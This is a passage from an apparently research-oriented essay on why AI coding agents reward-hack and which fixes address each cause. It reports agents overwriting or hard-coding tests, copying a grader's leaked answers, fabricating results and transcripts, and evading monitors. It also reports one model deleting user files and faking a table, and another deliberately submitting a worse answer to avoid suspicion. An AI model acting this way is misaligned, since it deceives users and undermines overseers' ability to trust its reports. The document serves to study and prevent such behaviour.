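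Another conjecture is that models cheat because they have learned to persist. Developers want a model that keeps trying when a task is difficult, and correctly assigned rewards favour such a model. This persistence could lead it to cheat when honest methods run out, even if no grader ever rewarded a cheat. TMAX-9B's behaviour after it deleted the financial documents seems to fit this conjecture, because the honest option was to report failure. Rogero mentions a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that did not hack standard tasks sometimes hacked harder versions. In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 and o3 cheated much less once they could stop and ask for help.

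None of this is strong evidence for the persistence conjecture, because a habit of rewarded cheating could produce the same pattern. Honest attempts at hard problems rarely earn reward, so a model trained with weak graders may learn to cheat mainly on hard problems. Wu and Tang's models returned to rewriting tests partly for this reason. Nobody seems to have published a test of the conjecture, which would require training a model on hard tasks with reliable graders and then checking whether it cheats.

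Finally, a model can pick up a cheat from the material in front of it. Hu and colleagues showed agents submissions from a hacking teammate as reference code for other tasks. The agents' parameters did not change, and they received no reward. With ten examples from a source that mostly used the configuration-file trick, the rate of confirmed hacks was:

| Agent that read the examples | Submissions with confirmed hacks |
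|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |

Hu and colleagues think the trick spread easily because the extra file resembles ordinary test infrastructure. Some agents may therefore have copied it without recognizing it as a cheat. The results differed between models, so the examples alone don't determine the outcome. But the experiment can't separate a model's willingness to cheat from its ability to recognize or reproduce the trick.

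### Is the model seeking reward?

A model that seeks reward would cheat because it expects a grader to approve. Alex Turner agrees that language models often cheat but denies that this shows they seek reward. A model can hard-code the answers to tests without representing reward, and Turner thinks nearly all observed cases are of this kind rather than attempts to increase the reward signal for its own sake.

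Turner doesn't think a model's stated reasons settle whether it values reward for its own sake. A model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a way of talking about AI that it learned from its training text, or pursuing reward as a means to something else. It may also value reward for its own sake, the possibility that Turner's 2022 essay argued against.

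Turner has since partly changed his view. In 2022 he argued that reward could become an agent's main goal only if the agent pursued it early in reinforcement learning, before it could know what reward was. He no longer endorses this argument, because pretrained language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. If a model sometimes reasons about how to get reward, and this leads to high scores, training can strengthen that reasoning. Turner also worries that models learn from their training text that clever AIs pursue reward, and then act accordingly. He now thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

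Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a "reward optimizer" on its own. He has said what published result would prove him wrong:

- Given a clear choice, the system takes reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, more than 70 percent of the time and in varied settings.
- It learned this from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions or demonstrations that told it to maximize reward.
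- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing stored values or deceiving whoever assigns the reward.

A second prediction needs more evidence that the behaviour came from reinforcement learning rather than from stories about AI. For example, researchers could reproduce the result in a model that had never read any text about AI.

One reader replied that models such as o3 do optimize for something close to reward, in a weak sense. On this view, o3 is trying to "solve the task", but it interprets the task as something closer to what a grader would accept than to what the person intended, so tampering with test code can count as solving it. The reader did not expect o3 to seize control of its reward signal and thought the tendency to aim for what a grader would accept might be limited to certain kinds of coding. But if that tendency grew stronger, reinforcement learning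 could become unsafe for much the same reasons as if it produced pure reward optimizers.

Turner and the reader agree that current evidence is against models being pure reward optimizers. They disagree about whether the weaker tendency to put graders ahead of users deserves similar concern. Turner's criteria can't settle this, because a model could show that tendency for years without ever tampering with its reward signal.

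Højmark and colleagues tested o3 for the weaker tendency. What they call a reward-seeker need not value reward for its own sake, and it may put its grader first in coding tasks but not in conversation. They first checked their method on three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, having trained one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please.

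They then applied the method to a copy of gpt-oss-120b that had been trained on reward hacking. Changing its beliefs about the grader's preferences shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A habit of rewarded cheating and reward-seeking can therefore both contribute to the behaviour. Practice at cheating may teach a model to attend to its grader, which gives it a reason to cheat in new situations.

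Højmark and colleagues also report more direct signs of reward-seeking. On tests designed to reveal it, two versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and acted to satisfy them in 39 to 42 percent. In one example they selected as striking, a user asked for an odd number, but visible metadata showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model followed the grader instead of the user.

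A case involving Claude Mythos is harder to interpret. According to Anthropic's account, which Højmark and colleagues cite, the model obtained the correct answers without authorization, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model trying only to maximize its immediate score would have submitted the perfect solution. The reasoning is consistent with trying to avoid getting caught, whether for the sake of reward or for some other purpose.

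None of this meets Turner's conditions. When o3 broke its promise to be honest, it was trying to finish the task, so it never had to choose between reward and finishing the task. It did not interfere with the reward signal either. The o3 versions also had no safety training, so they may behave differently from the model OpenAI released.

A reward-seeker could cheat in deployment because it wrongly believes something will score its work. The agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified transcripts for a check that OpenAI had apparently not implemented. Højmark and colleagues also count deployment monitors among the "graders" whose approval a model may seek. If a reward-seeker knows there is no grader, it has no approval to pursue, and they argue that nothing then ties its behaviour to what the developers intended. The theory doesn't predict cheating in that case, because the model could just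 as well work honestly or give up.

### When is the cheating goal misgeneralization?

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires correct feedback in training. If weak graders rewarded a model for special-casing tests, and it now does the same to a user's tests, the feedback was incorrect. The model learned specification gaming in training and continues it in deployment. METR explains the cheating it found in 2025 in this way. It describes the behaviour as having generalized to its tests, but that alone does not make it goal misgeneralization.

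If every reward was correct but the model learned to pursue "make the tests pass" instead of "write working code", its cheating would be goal misgeneralization. The persistence conjecture would also fit the definition, but only if the model could have completed the task honestly. After TMAX-9B deleted the financial documents, for example, it could no longer extract figures from them, so its fabricated table can't show that it had the skill but pursued another goal. One could argue that the intended task was then to report the loss, which it could easily have done, so the classification depends on what the user would have wanted after the accident.

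The perfect-labels experiment also fits the definition of goal misgeneralization fairly well. Under DeepMind's strict standard, whether feedback is correct depends only on the outputs it rewards, not the reasoning behind them, and the outputs in that experiment contained no hacks. The result is therefore goal misgeneralization if the model could still solve the problems but tried to pass the tests by other means. Someone who counts the reasoning as part of the output would say the feedback was wrong because it reinforced thoughts about cheating.

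Taylor and colleagues' models learned to cheat by imitation, so their later cheating continued what they had learned. The sabotage and deception that followed rewarded hacking in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment are harder cases. Training did not directly reward those acts, but it gave wrong feedback on the coding tasks. The model generalized in a way nobody intended, but the case falls outside Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization because part of the feedback was faulty.

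Reward-seeking may or may not be goal misgeneralization, depending on whether the training rewards were correct. A model could learn to satisfy graders even if the rewards were always correct, and this would be goal misgeneralization once a grader and a user disagreed. If the graders sometimes rewarded cheating, then training favoured putting the grader first.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

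No single published experiment separates these explanations, but an experiment combining two existing methods could. Researchers would use reinforcement learning to train two copies of one pretrained model on the same difficult coding problems, one with a grader that known tricks can fool and the other with a reliable grader. A third copy would get no reinforcement learning, to show how much the model cheats to begin with.

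The reliable grader would have to be better than the strict one Hu and colleagues used for checking. That grader blocked the three known tricks, but the two Qwen models still sometimes passed it, mainly by hard-coding the test answers. Test inputs the model had never seen would remove that shortcut. The problems would also have to be hard enough to make persistence useful, but not so hard that the model never solved any.

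The researchers would then give all the copies new tasks with an opportunity to cheat and no mention of scoring. Next, they would change each copy's beliefs about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did. One version would learn that graders reward finishing at any cost, while users want honest work. The other would learn the reverse. The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Copy trained with the weak grader | Copy trained with the reliable grader | Effect of changing beliefs about the grader |
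|---|---|---|---|
| Habit from rewarded cheating | Cheats often | Cheats about as rarely as the untrained copy | Small |
| Persistence learned from correct rewards | Cheats | Cheats when honest methods fail | Small |
| Reward-seeking | Cheats if it expects approval | Cheats if it expects approval | Large |

A mixed result is quite likely. The copy trained with the weak grader might both cheat more and be more sensitive to beliefs about the grader, which would mean that the cheating habit and the reward-seeking had grown together, as they seem to have done in gpt-oss-120b. Any cheating by the copy without reinforcement learning could come from its pretraining documents. Researchers could test that by removing text about reward hacking from the pretraining data of another copy, though this would cost much more.

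The beliefs would have to come from training, not from the prompt. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognize a choice between a grader and a user as a test. One model appeared to obey the user, but its stated reason was that graders would reward siding with the user.

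## Does the right label change the fix?

Better graders should help if a coding agent cheats because weak graders rewarded cheating, but they may not if it learned to cheat in some other way. Leike and colleagues made an early form of this argument in 2018, proposing a more accurate reward model as the fix for gaming and better protection for the reward process as the fix for tampering. They admitted that gaming might still be the greatest weakness of their approach in practice.

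When an agent behaves badly under a correct reward, some remedies still adjust the reward to steer the agent away from situations it handles badly, while others change the learner's inductive biases. In goal misgeneralization, a more accurate reward function would give the same scores in training as the old one. Designers therefore have to add training situations in which the intended and learned goals conflict, such as CoinRun levels where the coin is moved away from the end, or change which goal the learner tends to pick up.

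### One symptom, four causes

Suppose a coding agent reports that it has repaired a function that converts dates. All the tests pass, but the function still gets most dates wrong. The table lists four possible causes. A fix "hides" the problem if it stops the visible cheating but leaves the cause in place.

| Cause | What works | What wastes effort | What hides the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tests that check only three dates | Testing dates the agent has not seen | Locking the test file, which the agent never touched | Penalizing only the hard-coding that a monitor notices |
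| A writable grader, which the agent replaced | Scoring the code elsewhere, with a clean copy of the tests | Adding dates to a file the agent can overwrite | Telling the agent not to edit the file but leaving it writable |
| A habit from other training | Changing the data, rewards or prompts that taught it | Rewording a request that was already clear | Hardening this project's tests and assuming that the agent has changed |
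| An ambiguous request to "get the tests passing" | Saying what the function must do and which files may change | Retraining an agent that would obey a clear request | Locking the tests without explaining the task |

### Tests, graders and leaked answers

Locking files and strengthening tests stop different cheats, and some cheats get past both. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training AI agents, describes how developers isolated and restored protected test files so that an agent's edits could not affect its score. But their models also searched the version history of software projects for the real fix. A copied fix is correct, so it passes even a strict test without the agent altering the grader. The developers had to remove the history and any spare copies of the code.

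*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes two cases that show a similar difference. In one, OpenAI's o3 had to search a 50 MB log for entries that met certain conditions. It found the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them in two steps, while an honest search takes about eight. The grader accepted the answers because they were right. When Thaman removed the file, o3 did the search honestly.

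In the other case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small predictive model. It read the submission checker and found that it never loaded the trained model, so the agent made up plausible results and submitted an empty model file. Recomputing the results on hidden data exposed the cheating. Removing leaked answers would not have helped, because the agent had not used any.

A developer might instead penalize cheating that a monitor detects during training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that such penalties often failed because models learned to evade the monitor, but that including easier problems in training reduced cheating.

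### What hardening changes

Thaman tested 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The system logged commands and file access and used fixed rules to flag six kinds of exploit, including tampering, use of leaked answers and skipped steps. The exploit rate ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

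Thaman then hardened the test environment in four ways, separately and together:

| Change to the environment | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes that the agent must carry through its work | 5.2% |
| Checks on each intermediate step | 4.4% |
| Removal of files the task does not need | 4.1% |
| A protected grader outside the agent's workspace, with strict checks on format | 3.8% |
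| All four | 0.8% |

The four changes together hardly affected honest work. The models completed 82.8 percent of tasks with them and 83.2 percent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reductions from each change alone add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the original exploit rate of 6.5 percent, so some exploits must have been preventable by more than one change. But no single change brought the rate below 3.8 percent. The figures combine all kinds of exploit, so they don't directly confirm which change stops which kind.

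Hardening changed only the environment, so a model that cheats less in a hardened benchmark may cheat as much as before in a customer's project, where nobody has protected the files. Models facing the same loopholes also had very different exploit rates, so loopholes are only part of the cause. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its architecture and pretraining with R1-Zero, had a rate of only 0.6 percent. This suggests that something in their later training caused the difference, but all of that training differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

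Thaman also made the tasks harder to complete honestly without adding loopholes, through changes such as larger files and tighter time limits. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models. The rate for o3 rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent and the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0 to 1.8 percent, though the second increase is too small to be reliable on its own. Finding no exploits on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that a fix will work on hard ones.

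### When the habit is in the model

*Countdown-Code* gives unusually clear evidence that the best fix can be to change something other than the grader. In its task, a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, but it can also edit the file that checks the answer. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 15,600 answers from a stronger model. They had kept only answers that passed the tests, but about 1.2 percent of these had passed by cheating. After reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model cheated more than 96 percent of the time.

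Neither the original model nor a copy fine-tuned on data without cheats learned to cheat in the same reinforcement learning. The test file was writable in all three runs, so for this model, the writable file did little harm unless fine-tuning had first demonstrated the cheat. But two of the eight models tested learned to cheat without a demonstration, so a writable file could also be enough by itself.

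Locking the file afterwards would probably not have stopped the cheating. When the researchers tested the trained model on the coding benchmark HumanEval, 38 percent of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats, compared with 3 percent for the original model. The model had also switched from overwriting the tests to hard-coding their expected answers, which requires no access to the file.

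The researchers compared several repairs. All of them brought cheating in the original task below 20 percent, but they had different effects on honest performance:

| Repair | Share of problems the model really solved |
|---|---|
| Removing cheats from the fine-tuning data | About 78 percent, the highest of all |
| Reducing the reward for detected cheats | Recovered and kept improving |
| Asking the model to cheat, but only in training | Fell early, then partly recovered |
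| Telling the model not to alter the tests | About 40 percent with a mild instruction, zero with a strict one |

Reducing the reward for cheating worked even though it left some incentive to cheat. At the largest penalty, a cheat still earned 0.25, more than the 0 for a failure but less than the 1 for an honest success. A file comparison can detect every cheat in this task, but hard-coding is more difficult to detect, so a penalty for it would be less reliable.

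Developers usually improve the scoring until it matches their instructions. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inoculation Prompting* that their method instead changes the training instructions to match the flawed scoring. They trained a small model only on hard-coded solutions, with a prompt that asked for code that works only on the given test, and then switched to an ordinary prompt. With two of the four training prompts they tried, the model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training. It could still learn programming syntax from the bad examples, and it apparently learned to associate the hard-coding with the request for it. They tested this only with supervised fine-tuning. Africa and Holmes (2026) report in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* that later work found the method gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

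Africa and Holmes also show how inoculation can hide a problem. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on hard-coded solutions, using a version of inoculation that mixes in clean examples. Under prompts that did not ask for hard-coding, the model hard-coded 4.9 percent of the time, compared with 96.3 percent after training without inoculation. Given the training instruction or a close variant, it hard-coded 75.6 percent of the time, compared with 31.5 percent for the original model given the instruction. This matters little when a user wants hard-coded answers, but other prompts might trigger the behaviour by accident. Africa and Holmes cite evidence that a sentence resembling the training instruction can do so even if it means the opposite.

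Their own version replaces the English instruction with an invented token that users cannot type, which lowered the figure from 75.6 to 29.7 percent. They conclude that this too hides the behaviour rather than deleting it. Anthropic has still found ordinary inoculation useful enough to include in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training.

Recontextualization, a method from Azarbal and colleagues (2025), also leaves the reward function alone. As Africa and Holmes describe it, the model writes answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, and training then treats them as answers to prompts that permit it. In the simple policy-gradient update, recontextualization would replace the original prompt s with the permissive prompt s′:

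Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s′)

The reward R stays the same, even if a hard-coded answer earned it by passing a weak test. But the update now reinforces hard-coding as a response to permission, so the model doesn't learn to hard-code when told not to. If the discouraging prompt works, the model will also produce fewer cheats to learn from. This makes the method attractive when developers suspect their tests have gaps but can't find them all.

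Changing what a model learns may not be enough if the reward strongly favours cheating. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) examines a method that keeps the reward function but directs the updates from flagged cheats into separate parameters, which developers delete before deployment. In one version of a sorting task, cheating earned reward on some prompts but not on others, and the model did not learn to tell them apart. It tried to cheat on all of them and never learned to sort. Penalizing detected cheats worked slightly better because it made honest sorting worthwhile on more prompts.

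### When the request is at fault

An ambiguous request is the easiest of the four causes to test for, because the user can clarify it and try again. In ImpossibleBench, the strictest instructions almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating but only reduced o3's. But even a large drop in cheating does not prove that the original request was ambiguous, because a clear prohibition may also restrain a model that tends to cheat.

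When a request is ambiguous, stricter tests can make the problem worse. If nobody has told the agent whether 03/04 means 3 April or March 4, a hidden test will fail its code if it guesses wrong in good faith. In training, the resulting score of 0 would penalize legitimate work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes checks for this problem. When every attempt at a task failed, AI judges investigated whether the task was truly difficult, its requirements were incomplete, the environment was broken or the grading was wrong. Other judges checked whether hidden tests relied on assumptions that the task did not support.

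### The case for applying every repair

Developers often apply several fixes at once. The training process described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* scored code in a separate environment and removed traces of the solution from the version history. An additional AI judge inspected submissions that passed, and those it classified as successful cheats got zero reward. If a developer can do all this, asking whether a particular cheat was gaming or tampering may seem pointless.

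A problem can also have more than one cause. In *Countdown-Code*, the most dramatic cheating needed both a writable file and earlier examples of cheating. *Avalon-M1* (2026) sorts the faults its developers found in training environments into categories but notes that the categories overlap. Some faults had little to do with cheating. For example, if a session broke down and the environment returned a grade of 0, training treated the 0 as a real failure. Such errors were related to how the agent behaved, so they biased what it learned.

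A more ambitious argument is that a good enough reward would deal with every kind of failure. Leike and colleagues hoped that reward modelling could be "a one-stop solution" for misspecified incentives. They offered a simple proof that a suitable reward function exists. The function rewards the agent only when its history is one in which it behaves as intended. If such histories are possible, any policy that is optimal for this reward will behave as intended.

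Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't show that anyone can learn this function from feedback, or that training will find an optimal policy. Applying the proof would also require that the agent cannot replace the function and that training separates the intended goal from others.

The argument is still a good reason to repair the reward early. Accurate rewards stop reinforcing a cheat whether it began as an accident, a habit or a misunderstanding. Character training does not seem to be a substitute for repairing the reward. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gave models character training, meant to instil rules or values, and then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks they could cheat at. The character training did not prevent reward hacking, meaning cheating on later test tasks.

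### When the diagnosis can wait

Skipping the diagnosis is reasonable when the repairs are easy and the only aim is a trustworthy result. A benchmark's owner can adopt all four of Thaman's changes without knowing which would have been enough. A user with a broken date function can clarify the request, protect the tests and try the function on new dates in less time than investigating the agent's training would take.

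The cause matters more when cheating persists after developers fix the graders. They should first rescore a sample of training attempts with an independent check, because the repaired graders may still have gaps. If the scores match, further work on the graders is unlikely to help much. Testing the model with an unambiguous request and an acceptable way to give up would show how much the instructions contribute. Comparing saved versions of the model from different stages of training could show when the cheating began.

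Such a comparison can mislead if it stops too early. In *Countdown-Code*, only 3 percent of Qwen3-8B's HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats after contaminated fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, the figure was 17 percent. Without the contaminated fine-tuning, the same model did not learn to cheat in the original task during reinforcement learning. The contaminated examples had therefore left a tendency to cheat that the first HumanEval test did not reveal.

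Developers also need to know why a model cheated before they release it into projects they don't control, because a monitor or a locked file may have stopped the cheating only in the settings they tested.

### What to report

People who report a failure can make it useful to readers with different vocabularies by stating five facts. These are the objective, who set it, whether the score trained the model, what the model altered and what it had permission to do. Two of the cases above would look like this:

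| | o3 searching the log | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Countdown-Code* |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Find the entries that meet given conditions | Pass the tests, as a proxy for solving an arithmetic puzzle |
| Who set it | The benchmark's designer | The researchers |
| Did the score train the model? | No | Yes |
| What did the model alter? | Only its own output, using copied answers | The function that checks answers |
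| What did it have permission to do? | Use the task's files, though the instructions did not mention the grader's answer file | Supply an expression, though nothing blocked edits to the tests |

Some entries will have to be "unknown", such as the one for alterations if nobody logged file changes.
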